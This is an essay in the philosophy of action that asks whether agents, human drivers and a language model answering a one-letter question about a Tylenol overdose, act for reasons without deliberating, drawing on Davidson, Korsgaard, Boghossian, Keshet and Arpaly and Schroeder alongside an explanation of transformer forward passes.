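# Acting for reasons without explicit deliberation in humans and language models

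## What acting for a reason means, and how a language model picks a word

To act for a reason is to do something because of a consideration that, from the agent's point of view, counts in favour of doing it. Sometimes people deliberate first, as when a tenant compares the merits of two flats before signing for one. Far more often they brake, catch a falling glass, answer a question or hold a door without weighing anything, yet they can usually say why if asked. Philosophers of action have several competing accounts of how this is possible. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the question in a new form because they can give an answer without first writing out any reasoning.

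Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the ball case, a ball rolls into a residential street, and a driver brakes at once because a child may follow it. No child is in sight, and she does not say the word "child" to herself or anyone else. In the dose case, a user tells a language model that his flatmate has swallowed 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feels fine. He asks whether he should (A) let her sleep or (B) take her to hospital, and tells the model to answer with one letter only. The model answers B. When he says 1,000 mg instead, it answers A.

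*Acetaminophen overdose*, a page on MedlinePlus, the US government's health information service, warns that people often think acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, is very safe, but that it can kill in large doses. B is therefore the right answer because of a poisoning that the flatmate does not yet feel. Nobody mentions poisoning in the dose case, just as nobody mentions a child in the ball case. In what sense, then, did the child move the driver to act, and did the poisoning move the model in the same sense, or at all?

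### Justifying, motivating and merely explaining

The word "reason" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes. A normative reason counts in favour of an act and helps to justify it, whether or not anyone acts on it. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, for example, is a reason for a finance minister to introduce one. A motivating reason is the consideration for which somebody acted, and it may be a bad one. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Other facts explain an act without counting in favour of it or being the consideration the agent acted on. Othello's jealousy helps to explain why he kills Desdemona, but the consideration he acts on is that she has been unfaithful, which is false.

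Othello's case also shows that a motivating reason can rest on a mistake. Some philosophers say that he acted for a reason that was a false proposition; others say that he had only an apparent reason. The dispute matters little for the driver, because her consideration is that a child *may* follow the ball. That was reasonable given what she could see, even if the ball rolled out of an empty garden.

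There is a normative reason to take the flatmate to hospital. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* gives a similar example, in which a person's having swallowed a lethal poison is a reason for paramedics to give an antidote. But that kind of reason may not be what led the model to answer B. If training had left the model with a tendency to choose the second of any two options, that tendency would fully explain the answer, and the reason for going to hospital would have played no part. Similarly, if a driver has a good reason to stop but her foot hits the brake only because her leg cramps, she doesn't stop for that reason.

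### Davidson's "because"

The modern form of this problem comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson used "rationalization" to mean an explanation that gives the agent's reason for acting, rather than an excuse made up afterwards. Such an explanation makes the action intelligible as a sensible thing to do by showing what the agent saw in it.

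On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a moral view, a habit of taste or a passing urge. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together a primary reason. A driver who brakes for a child, for example, wants to avoid hitting the child and believes that braking now is a way to do that. People explaining an action usually need to mention only the attitude or the belief, since the other is obvious.

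A primary reason rationalizes an action only under some description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, and his wish to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler. In the dose case, the model's output is likewise both a letter and, given how the user laid out the question, a recommendation. Nothing about Tylenol favours the letter B as such. If the poisoning was a reason for anything here, it was a reason for recommending hospital, so we would expect the letter to change if the user swapped the options.

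So far this describes only what it is to have a reason that fits what one does. Davidson saw that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being the reason why she did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may take herself to have both reasons and yet act on only one of them, even though both fit the act equally well. An account of acting for reasons has to explain what it means for her to vacuum *because* of that one.

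Davidson held that the "because" is causal, meaning that the primary reason for an action is its cause. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, held instead that giving a reason redescribes the action and places it in a familiar pattern of rules, practices and aims, without citing a cause. Davidson took up A. I. Melden's example of a driver who raises his arm to signal as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises his arm. Davidson replied that all of this could be true without showing that the driver raised his arm for that reason, because the pattern includes the reason and the action but leaves out the connection between them.

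This reply has persuaded most philosophers. Sylvan and Chang, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, describe a continuing tradition of dissent that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that the relevant question "why?" asks for reasons, not causes. Davidson's own account was also incomplete, because his essay gives only necessary conditions, as Speaks (2004) points out in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the later, fuller theory, which says that the right mental states must cause the action "in the right way". That phrase is meant to exclude deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes the act it favours, but by a route that keeps the act from being done for that reason.

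The dose case as it stands gives some evidence about the "because", but not much. The answer changes from B to A when the dose falls to 1,000 mg, so the model is not simply picking the second option every time. But it could still be using a cruder rule, such as one that links a large number next to a drug's name with the word "hospital". Such a rule would respond to the dose even if nothing in the model represented a poisoning.

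### Four meanings of "without deliberation"

People say that someone acted "without thinking" in at least four different conditions, which need not occur together.

The simplest is acting without deliberating. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes practical reason as the capacity to settle, through reflection, what to do. To deliberate in this sense is to go through considerations on purpose, usually in steps. The driver does not do this, and Davidson's account does not require her to. Anscombe, following Aristotle, thought that the practical syllogism, whose premises state what the agent wants and how to get it, corresponds to a piece of reasoning. Davidson thought it belonged only to the analysis of what a reason is. He held that one can always construct the premises with a little ingenuity, but that this does not show the agent ever went through them.

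Acting without awareness of one's reason is different from acting without deliberation, since it can happen to people who deliberate at length. Sylvan and Chang imagine a person who congratulates his nemesis on an award and tells a friend that it was the decent thing to do. His therapist later tells him that he really did it out of a desire to be liked. He had a reason in mind and could state it easily, but he acted on a different one.

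Someone can also be aware of a reason but unable to state it. A cook may take a pan off the heat because she notices that the smell has changed, yet have no words for the change. In the dose case, the user's rule that the model answer with only one letter prevents it from stating a reason. If he drops the rule and asks why, the model will very likely write a sentence about overdoses. But that sentence comes from further computation on a longer prompt, so it does not by itself show what produced the B.

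Finally, someone might act on a consideration without representing it *as* a reason. The driver may notice that a child could run out, and brake because of that, without also thinking that this counts in favour of braking. According to an influential view, she must have something like that thought to be acting for a reason. Some defenders of this view require a belief that the consideration is a reason, while others require only that it seem to be one, much as a stick in water seems bent. They can cite an example adapted from Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio from a brute disposition and sees nothing to be said for doing so. He does not seem to be acting for a reason. Critics answer that animals and small children seem to act for reasons but may lack the concepts to represent anything as good or as a reason.

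In the ball case, we can be certain only that the driver did not deliberate. She can say a moment later what she braked for, which suggests that she was aware of it, or close to aware. Whether she took it as a reason depends on how much "taking" requires. We know even less about the dose case, which stipulates only that the model wrote no reasoning before its letter. To see what could have happened instead of written reasoning, we need to know how the model produces the letter.

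### How a transformer produces one token

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) briefly describes the design. The model works on tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words or parts of words. "Tylenol" might well take two or three. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises this list many times using the surrounding text.

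The vector at each position in the text is known as the residual stream. It serves as a running record that every part of the network reads and adds to. At the bottom of the network it encodes little more than which token stands there. The network consists of a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to the record. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

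$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the record after layer $\ell$. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, weighted by how relevant each is in context. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. For a sense of scale, Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a record of 4,096 numbers at each position.

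Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the last position in the prompt is the only one with access to all of it, and the next token depends on the record there. The residual stream is also the only channel between layers and between positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. Any information about poisoning that gets from the words "8,000 mg of Tylenol" to the answer travels through the records in the residual stream, so researchers who experiment on the insides of models look for it there.

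After the last layer, the network converts the final record into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{probability of token } k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so differences between scores become ratios between probabilities. For example, if B scored 2 points more than A and the other tokens had negligible probability, B would be about 7.4 times as likely as A, or roughly 88% against 12%. If B led by 6 points, its probability would be more than 99%.

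The system then has to output one token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to sample the token from the probabilities, though the system can also pick the most likely one. With sampling and the 88% figure, the user would get an A about one time in eight, and no consideration would explain why that run differed from the others. If the model has a reason in the dose case, that reason has to explain the probabilities rather than which token was sampled.

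### One pass, or many

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in a probability for every possible next token. Even a single pass involves many steps, because each layer updates the record at every position in the prompt. A prompt of forty tokens in a 32-layer model means 1,280 updates. The network could link "Tylenol" with a risk to the liver at the position of that word, well before any computation at the last position uses that link.

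Within one position, information in a pass flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention can fetch information from earlier positions, but each layer receives only what the previous layer produced there, so a result from layer 30 cannot feed into layer 5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contrasts this with the brain, where theories of conscious access give recurrent loops a large role. When each step of a calculation needs the result of the last, the number of layers therefore limits how many steps a pass can perform. Gaperon can perform at most 64 operations in a row, two for each layer.

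Reasoning text removes this limit. When a model writes more than one token, the system appends each new token to the input and runs the network again, so the probability of a whole text is a product of single steps. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, after a prompt $q$, it is

$$P(abc \mid q) = P(a \mid q) \times P(b \mid qa) \times P(c \mid qab)$$

If the user lets the model write three sentences before its letter, one of them may contain the word "overdose". The top layer produces that word in one pass and the bottom layer takes it in on the next, so the probability of B now depends on it as well as on the user's own words. The model can feed a result back in this way with each token it writes. Anyone can also read about the poisoning in the text, which makes the process look much more like deliberation. The text does not prove that the poisoning settled the answer, just as talk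 of decency did not prove that decency moved the man who congratulated his nemesis. In the one-letter version there is no such text, visible or hidden, so anything the model works out between prompt and letter is worked out in the records of one pass.

The fact that a language model computes which token is likely does not show that it has no reasons. Millière and Buckner call a closely related inference the redescription fallacy. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, but they then train it further for other purposes, and a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. Nor does a correct answer show that the model acted for a reason. Even if B was the right answer and there was an excellent reason to choose it, the model may not have chosen B for that reason. Davidson's point about the "because" applies here too.

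How we should judge the dose case depends on four disputed points. Philosophers disagree about what kind of causation makes a consideration the reason for which an agent acts, rather than just one of the causes of the action. Researchers have to establish whether a model computes considerations such as the poisoning within a single pass and uses them to reach its answer. If it does, people also dispute whether this silent computation is a kind of deliberation or something more like an automatic response. The last point is whether a language model has any aims that the poisoning could bear on, since a reason, at least on Davidson's account, requires a pro attitude as well as a belief.

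## The view that reasons must be reflected on or endorsed

Davidson requires only that the right belief and pro attitude cause an action in the right way. Some philosophers who follow Kant think this leaves out the agent. A belief and a desire could cause a person's movement without her playing any part in it, and it would then be odd to say that she acted for a reason. On their view, a person acts for a reason only if she endorses the consideration that moves her.

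### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard gives the best-known version of this view in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992. She starts from a difference between human minds and those of other animals. An animal attends to the world and acts directly on its desires, while a human being can also attend to her own desires and perceptions. Someone who feels an impulse to act can therefore step back from it and ask whether to act on it, though Korsgaard denies that people know their own minds with certainty.

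Once a person has asked that question, the impulse no longer settles what she does. She needs a reason, and merely having the desire can't be one, since she is asking whether she should act on it. It becomes a reason only if she endorses it on reflection. For Korsgaard, the word "reason" therefore refers to "a kind of reflective success". Following Kant, she holds that a reflective mind must endorse a desire before it can act on it, which means saying to itself that the desire is a reason.

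In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) uses "ground" for a representation that causes an animal to do what it does. She thinks animals perceive things as already calling for a response, so they see a predator as something to avoid or food as something to eat. People are aware of such grounds *as* potential grounds, and this awareness opens a gap between the ground and the action. To cross the gap, a person has to endorse the way the ground would operate on her, and this endorsement turns what would have been merely a cause into a reason.

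This is also meant to explain why actions belong to people. Korsgaard writes that a twitch comes from a muscle and a slip comes from the ice, but walking comes from the walker as a whole. An impulse that moves someone without her endorsement is more like the twitch. In an earlier essay, Korsgaard supports the point with Thomas Nagel's example of a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire and his belief that he is looking at a pencil sharpener cause his action but don't make sense of it. If he were reconditioned to use a drinks machine, his behaviour would be correct, but in Korsgaard's view he would be no more rational than before, because he still would not see for himself how the belief and the desire bear on the action.

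If endorsement has to be an episode in which someone steps back from an impulse and approves it, then the driver in the ball case did not brake for a reason, because she had no time to approve anything. She saw the ball as something to brake for, and braked, much as Korsgaard says animals respond to predators. This conclusion is hard to accept, because it would also mean that people do most things in a day for no reason, including saying nearly everything they say in conversation.

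Korsgaard's own texts suggest a milder reading. When she writes that the mind needs a reason before it can go forward, she adds "at least as long as it reflects", and the driver is not reflecting. In a footnote, she argues that a person who acts on whatever desire she has at the moment still treats that desire as a reason, and so commits herself to a principle, even if she never thinks about it. In *Acting for a Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) holds that to be motivated by a reason is to respond to something while being conscious that the response is appropriate. The driver could meet that condition without any earlier thought if she was aware, as she braked, that braking was appropriate.

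### Taking and being able to endorse

Paul Boghossian defends a similar requirement for inference, called the taking condition. Hlobil reports in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* that the condition requires a thinker to take his premises to support his conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. The counterpart for action requires an agent to take a consideration to favour what she does, and to do it because of that.

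Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends the condition against the charge that it makes ordinary thinking too intellectual. He describes a range of inferences, from fully explicit ones, in which someone asks herself what follows from a belief, to quick ones such as "it rained last night, so the streets are wet". In the quick ones, the thinker does not seem to have any conscious thought about what supports what. Boghossian argues that she must still take the premise to support the conclusion, but tacitly, because otherwise nothing would separate the inference from a mere association. He imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he does not base it on the first, so he has not reasoned, even badly.

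Everyday activities also involve tacit guidance. People learn the steps for unlocking an iPhone as explicit rules, and later follow them while thinking about other things. If the phone fails to respond, they try to recall the rule. Similarly, a tennis player may intend to use a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. During a rally, she can act on that intention without drawing an inference from it.

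The ball case resembles these examples. The driver sees the ball and expects that a child may follow it, which Boghossian would count as a quick inference, and she then brakes much as the tennis player makes her stroke. If a passenger asked why she had stopped, she could say that a child might have run out, *so* she braked. Boghossian treats the aptness of words like "so" as a sign of a taking. On this version of the view, she therefore braked for a reason.

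It is less clear whether the driver needed a tacit taking to do so. Boghossian admits he has not proved that inference requires one. He rejects two rival accounts and says he cannot think of a better way to do without takings. Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition, partly because of how he compares inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that the condition is coherent but argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. The driver's "so" is some evidence that she took the child to favour braking. But she could have used the word just as aptly if the thought of the child had simply made her brake and she could report this afterwards.

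An even weaker version doesn't require the person to take the consideration to be a reason when she acts, only that she could endorse it if someone put it to her. Suppose a man keeps putting off his annual check-up, saying he is too busy, when he is really afraid of bad news. When his wife points this out, he sees that she is right, decides that fear is a poor reason and books an appointment. He never endorsed the fear, but he could accept or reject it, and rejecting it changed what he did. Another man might reject his fear just as sincerely and still stay away. It would be hard to hold him answerable for staying away, yet fear would still seem to be his reason. This version therefore seems to capture whether people can answer for their reasons rather than whether they have them. The driver easily meets its condition, because she would readily accept her reason.

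### Recognition and the regress

Critics of Korsgaard have reduced her requirement to what they call the guidance condition, under which a person acts for a reason only if she recognizes some consideration as a reason and this recognition motivates her to act. (Frankfurt uses "guidance" in an unrelated sense, for the control of a movement.) Peter Railton objected that the recognition could itself simply happen to a person, so that she would need a further recognition behind it, and so on without end.

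Korsgaard's answer relies on constitutive principles, which define what it is to engage in an activity. Putting one foot in front of the other is such a principle for walking. People can follow a constitutive principle badly, as a poor swimmer does who splashes about without getting far, but people who aren't even trying to follow it aren't engaged in the activity. One constitutive principle of action is to take the means to one's ends. If that principle guides the driver when she recognizes the child as a reason to brake, she needs no further reason to follow it, because she could not act at all without following it.

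This answer leads to a dilemma over whether the guidance condition also applies to following a principle. If it does, the driver must recognize that braking accords with the principle and that this is a reason to brake, so the regress continues. If it does not, she can direct herself by a principle without recognizing it as a reason, and it is unclear why she could not direct herself by the thought of the child in the same way. Korsgaard might reply that principles and reasons simply differ in this respect. But she introduced recognition to exclude behaviour that fits a reason by luck, and someone's habit of recognizing certain things as reasons might also fit a principle by luck.

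The dilemma is most serious if recognition is an extra step that turns a caused movement into an action. Korsgaard's later account has no such step, because on that account the awareness is part of being moved. But a defender of this account has to explain what the awareness is and why it could not be as blind as the impulse it accompanies.

### Must the driver think of the child as a reason?

Despite the regress, some cases are hard to explain without requiring that the agent recognise the reason. In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein imagines someone with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and sprints in panic to the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and he leaves because of it. But Silverstein denies that the man acts for a reason, because he does not respond to the alarm's justifying force, the fact that it counts in favour of leaving. The driver responds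 just as quickly, and also to a good reason, so if she acts for a reason and he doesn't, something else must explain the difference.

Silverstein sets out an argument that many philosophers accept. To act for a reason, an agent must respond to its justifying force, or at least to the force it appears to have. She can do that only by representing the consideration *as* a reason. It follows that people who act for reasons always think of those reasons as justifying what they do. Silverstein rejects this conclusion because people can go on deliberating after they have settled what they have most reason to do, and because they often act against their own judgment. One of the two premises must therefore be false.

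Kieran Setiya denies that people must see their reason for acting as a justification. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house in his underwear and leaves his family inside. When challenged, he admits that the danger to himself does not justify running away, but says it is still why he is running. Setiya holds that acting for a reason requires the ability to explain what one is doing, which is distinct from the ability to respond to justifications. Silverstein objects that the two abilities always occur together and that Setiya cannot explain why. Anyone who thinks that dogs or babies act for reasons will dispute that the two abilities always occur together.

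David Velleman rejects the second premise, and Silverstein prefers this reply. Someone can have thoughts about Clark Kent, and so about Superman, without knowing that they are the same man. Similarly, a person might respond to the justifying force of a reason under some other description. But that description has to pick out the same property. If it picked out a property that merely accompanied the justifying force, she would be responding to that property instead. The reply therefore requires a reductive account of reasons, on which being a reason is identical to a property we can describe without words like "reason" or "ought".

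Suppose, for illustration, that for a consideration to be a reason is simply for it to show that an act would serve the agent's ends. The driver who responds to the fact that braking might save a child would then be responding to its justifying force, whether or not she thought of it as a reason. The same could be true of a language model, if it had ends. Philosophers who reject every such reduction have to give up one of the other claims.

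### The case against "intellectualism"

If the driver does have to take the child to be a reason, that might mean judging, truly or falsely, that the child is one. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix criticizes a view like this, which he calls intellectualism. Intellectualists, among whom he counts Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Joseph Raz, regard practical reason as a kind of theoretical reason. On their view, people use it to discover facts about reasons to act, as they use other kinds of theoretical reason to discover facts about trees or numbers, and they make decisions with a separate capacity, the will. Fix is not attacking the demand that people think before they act. The division between reason and will seems to explain how someone can judge that she should work on her paper and yet go dancing, and how she can choose between two roads when she sees no reason to prefer either.

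Fix replies that a judgment of this sort succeeds if it is accurate, and nothing in its nature leads to action. Intellectualists can add that the will has its own principle, to decide in line with one's judgment. Fix compares this to a country whose only law is to follow the laws of Luxembourg. Anyone there who breaks a Luxembourg law also breaks her own country's law, but Luxembourg still has no authority over her. He then imagines a creature that can judge correctly what others have reason to do but by nature has no will, and so cannot act. If intellectualism is true, its judgments are of the same kind as ours. Fix concludes that we could then act only in accordance with our judgments, never *from* them. And since a person has a reason to act only if she can act from her grasp of it, there would be no reasons for us to make judgments about.

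An intellectualist can challenge the step from this creature to human beings. Two judgments can be alike in themselves but differ in what they are connected to, and the intellectualist can say that acting from a judgment takes only the right connection to a will. Fix thinks such a connection would be an accident, no better than Luxembourg's link to the other country. Even if he is right, his argument does not count against Korsgaard, because he shares her view that practical reason *is* the human will. On his account, a practical thought brings about what it represents, so the driver's braking can itself carry out the thought. She need not first judge that the child is a reason and then decide to brake.

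### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Fix does not discuss language models, but many people think of them as something like his creature, able to state what people should do but not to act. Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues for a conclusion of this kind. It concerns moral responsibility rather than acting for reasons, but along the way he denies that reasons guide what models write. His argument has five steps:

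1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Such agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack this free will.
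5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog for her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet calls the first kind intrinsic and the second derived. Self-attributed action requires the ability to take what one does as one's own.

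The first premise is plausible. Keshet contrasts a liar, whom we can blame, with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The best reply limits what follows from the premise. A two-year-old who hides a toy so that her brother won't take it seems to do so for a reason, though nobody holds her morally responsible. A model could likewise answer for a reason without being responsible for the answer. Silverstein would disagree with part of this, since he thinks anyone who acts for reasons can be criticized for acting on bad ones, but such criticism need not be moral blame.

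In the second premise, self-attribution must be something an agent *can* do rather than something she does each time, or the driver would fail the test. Understood this way, it is close to the ability to acknowledge a reason as her own when asked. The demand for intrinsic intentionality is more controversial. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a state that carries information about poisoning and affects what the system does next might be about poisoning whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet replies that matching inputs to outputs does not make a system's states meaningful for it. This reply is insufficient because functionalists also care about the causal roles of states *inside* a system, which can differ between systems with the same inputs and outputs.

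The conclusion follows without the third premise, but that premise lets Keshet answer compatibilists, who think an action can be free if it has the right kind of cause, such as a mechanism that responds to reasons. He accepts this but says that models do not meet even that standard, because statistical correlations govern what they do.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. To support it, Keshet points out that models learn to predict tokens. He also relies on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet adds, correctly, that sampling from probabilities is not choosing, but the random draw does not show what determined the probabilities. He extends his view to models that write reasoning text because, he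 argues, a model that writes several solutions and picks the most frequent one has not weighed them as reasons.

The best reply to this premise is that a statistical description and a description in terms of reasons may both be true. A complete account of the driver's neurons might not mention a child either. Inferring from a model's training that it has no reasons would come close to the redescription fallacy. To show that it responds to correlations rather than to reasons, we would need evidence about what happens inside it.

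Keshet answers two further objections. The first draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. Keshet replies that a useful attribution does not make the beliefs meaningful to the system. The second is that fluent moral argument shows agency. Keshet replies that a model may say people ought to keep their promises and elsewhere justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. This overstates the case, because a model may well revise what it said when a user points out the conflict. But the revision usually lasts only as long as the conversation, since chatting with a model does not retrain it. This seems a better reason to doubt that models have commitments.

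### The dose case

On the strict version, the model does not answer B for a reason. It writes nothing that questions whether to follow a tendency to say B. It might represent such a tendency without writing about it, but the dose case gives no sign that it does. The driver fails the same test, so anyone who denies on this ground alone that the model acts for a reason must also deny that she does. If the user allowed reasoning text, the model might write out the questions Korsgaard describes, but Keshet would say that it was still only producing likely words.

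On the taking version, the model answered B for a reason only if something inside the pass represented the poisoning and treated it as favouring hospital, and the answer depended on that. A crude link between large numbers, drug names and the word "hospital" would be more like the gloomy man's association. Boghossian excludes machines because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for their reasoning, not the machines themselves. But he stipulates that the kind of inference he is interested in involves responsibility, so we cannot conclude from this exclusion whether the model took the poisoning to favour hospital.

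The model comes closest to meeting the version that requires only an ability to endorse one's reasons. If asked why it chose B, it could cite the poisoning, and if the user showed that this was a poor reason, it could reject it and answer differently for the rest of the conversation. Even then, the consideration it endorsed might have had no influence on its choice of B. People make that mistake too. The man who put off his check-up said that he was too busy, but a fear had been keeping him away before his wife corrected him. Whether the model has anything comparable depends on what happened in the forward pass that produced the letter.

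## Arpaly and Schroeder: acting for reasons comes before deliberation

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012) that people can deliberate only because they can already act for reasons without deliberating. They therefore disagree with philosophers who ground acting for reasons in reflection. Their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014) builds a larger theory on this argument. If they are right, a model's writing nothing before its letter is not by itself evidence that it lacked a reason.

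Arpaly and Schroeder start from the observation that people seldom deliberate. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Arpaly says that people do deliberate about some things, such as planning a long trip or doing long division, but that if we deliberated every time we acted, we would never get through the day. Someone in a witty conversation has no time to weigh each sentence, and the wittier she is, the faster she replies. But a good joke still depends on what the other person has just said and on what would be funny about it, so it is not a reflex.

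A defender of deliberation can accept all this and still say that joking counts as acting for a reason only because the person deliberated at some other time, or could have. Arpaly and Schroeder try to rule out this reply with their main argument.

### The regress argument

The argument begins with the simplest version of the opposing view, on which nobody acts for a reason without deliberating first:

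1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity. People can start it, break it off and choose what to consider next.
2. People deliberate for reasons, as they do other voluntary things.
3. Suppose that nobody does anything for a reason unless she first deliberates about doing it.
4. Then nobody can deliberate for a reason unless she first deliberates about deliberating.
5. That earlier deliberation is also voluntary, so it requires another before it, and so on without end.
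6. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, so nobody ever does anything for a reason.
7. But people do act for reasons, so the supposition in step 3 is false.

A tenant choosing between two flats compares the rents, then considers the commute because she often works late. She may have made a list of things to consider, but she also put the commute on that list for a reason, and that reason did not come from a list. At some point, one thought must lead her to a sensible next thought without her deciding that it should. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude, as Koi explains in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, that the abilities on which agency rests must be nondeliberative and nonvoluntary.

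An opponent might reject step 2 and claim that deliberation is the one voluntary activity that people need not do for reasons. But if the tenant starts thinking about the commute for no reason, her deliberation is a series of thoughts that happen to occur to her, and it is hard to see how it could give her a reason for signing a lease. If she does start thinking about it for a reason, but without deliberating about whether to, then she has acted for a reason without deliberation, which is what Arpaly and Schroeder wanted to prove is possible.

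In his review of *In Praise of Desire*, Richard Holton calls the regress argument "somewhat inconclusive", because such arguments are hard to defend conclusively and opponents have several replies left. The most natural replies allow a looser connection between an act and the deliberation behind it.

### Past, present and merely possible deliberation

The regress arises even if the driver in the ball case deliberates too fast to notice while she brakes. If she carries out that deliberation for reasons, she needs a second one to go with it, and a third, all within the same half second. A defender could say instead that this rapid process is not voluntary. But then the driver is not going through considerations on purpose, and the process is the kind that Arpaly and Schroeder say must exist.

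It is more plausible that she deliberated in the past. She may have thought about balls and children when she was learning to drive, and now she acts on the result. Many habits begin this way. But that earlier deliberation was itself something she did for reasons, and on this view she could do so only because she had deliberated even earlier. No earlier deliberation could explain how a person carried out her first one for reasons.

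Past deliberation also cannot explain many of the things people do for the first time, including most of what they say in conversation. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a post about her recent work, Arpaly denies that people used to deliberate about such things and have since become skilled enough to do it fast. Even a driver who once resolved to brake for balls has to respond to the situation in front of her. If the ball is rolling behind a high fence, she drives on, although her resolution included no exception for fences.

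The weakest requirement is that the driver *could* have deliberated and would then have decided to brake. She would not need time for an endless series of deliberations, because a merely possible deliberation doesn't have to be carried out. But suppose one driver brakes because of the child and another because her leg cramps, and both would have decided to brake if they had deliberated. The same possible deliberation is available to both, so it can't explain why only the first braked for a reason. The requirement also presupposes what it should explain, since the driver in the imagined deliberation would have to move from thought to thought for reasons.

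A defender can answer that only the first driver uses her ability to respond to the danger to a child, and that she would use the same ability if she deliberated. At this point, the disagreement seems small to me.

 It makes the ability basic and deliberation one of its uses, which is what Arpaly and Schroeder believe.

Arpaly and Schroeder still think deliberation can be useful. *In Praise of Desire* describes reasoning as performing mental actions that help us settle what to think or do. The tenant can write down the full yearly cost of each flat and so respond to a difference she could not have held in her head. But the written figures help her only because she already responds sensibly to figures.

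### Causing an act in virtue of rationalizing it

The regress argument shows at most that some nondeliberative process lets people act for reasons. Arpaly and Schroeder return to Davidson's beliefs and desires to explain that process. In the book, and in "A Causal Theory of Acting for Reasons" (2015), they hold that a person acts for a reason when her beliefs and desires cause the act, and cause it because they rationalize it. The driver's wish to protect the child and her belief that braking would do so make braking sensible. She brakes for a reason if the wish and belief cause her to brake partly because they make braking sensible.

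A key roughly illustrates what "in virtue of" adds. It has a colour, a weight and a shape, but it opens the door because its shape fits the lock. Beliefs and desires also have many properties, and can have effects through any of them. For example, a sudden thought might make someone jump, whatever it was about.

The addition matters for Nagel's man with the pencil sharpener, once someone has reconditioned him to use a drinks machine. His desire and belief now cause an act that they rationalize. But conditioning could have linked the same desire to any act, sensible or not, so the fact that this act makes sense plays no part in causing it. Arpaly and Schroeder can therefore agree with Korsgaard that something is missing, without adding the further thought that she requires. They can say much the same of Boghossian's gloomy man, whose cheerful thought causes a gloomy one, but not by supporting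 it.

No further thought is necessary, so there is no regress of recognitions either. The driver's attitudes have to rationalize braking, and the fact that they do has to affect what she does, but she doesn't have to notice that they rationalize it. Arpaly says that acting for reasons does not require the ability to regard something as a reason.

The phrase "in virtue of" does not explain how the content of the driver's belief affects what she does. A key's fit is a physical relation between pieces of metal, and it is easy to see how it lets the bolt turn. Rationalizing is a relation between what attitudes are about and what someone does, but nerve cells move the driver's foot by electrical and chemical means. Every theory on which people act because of what they believe faces this problem.

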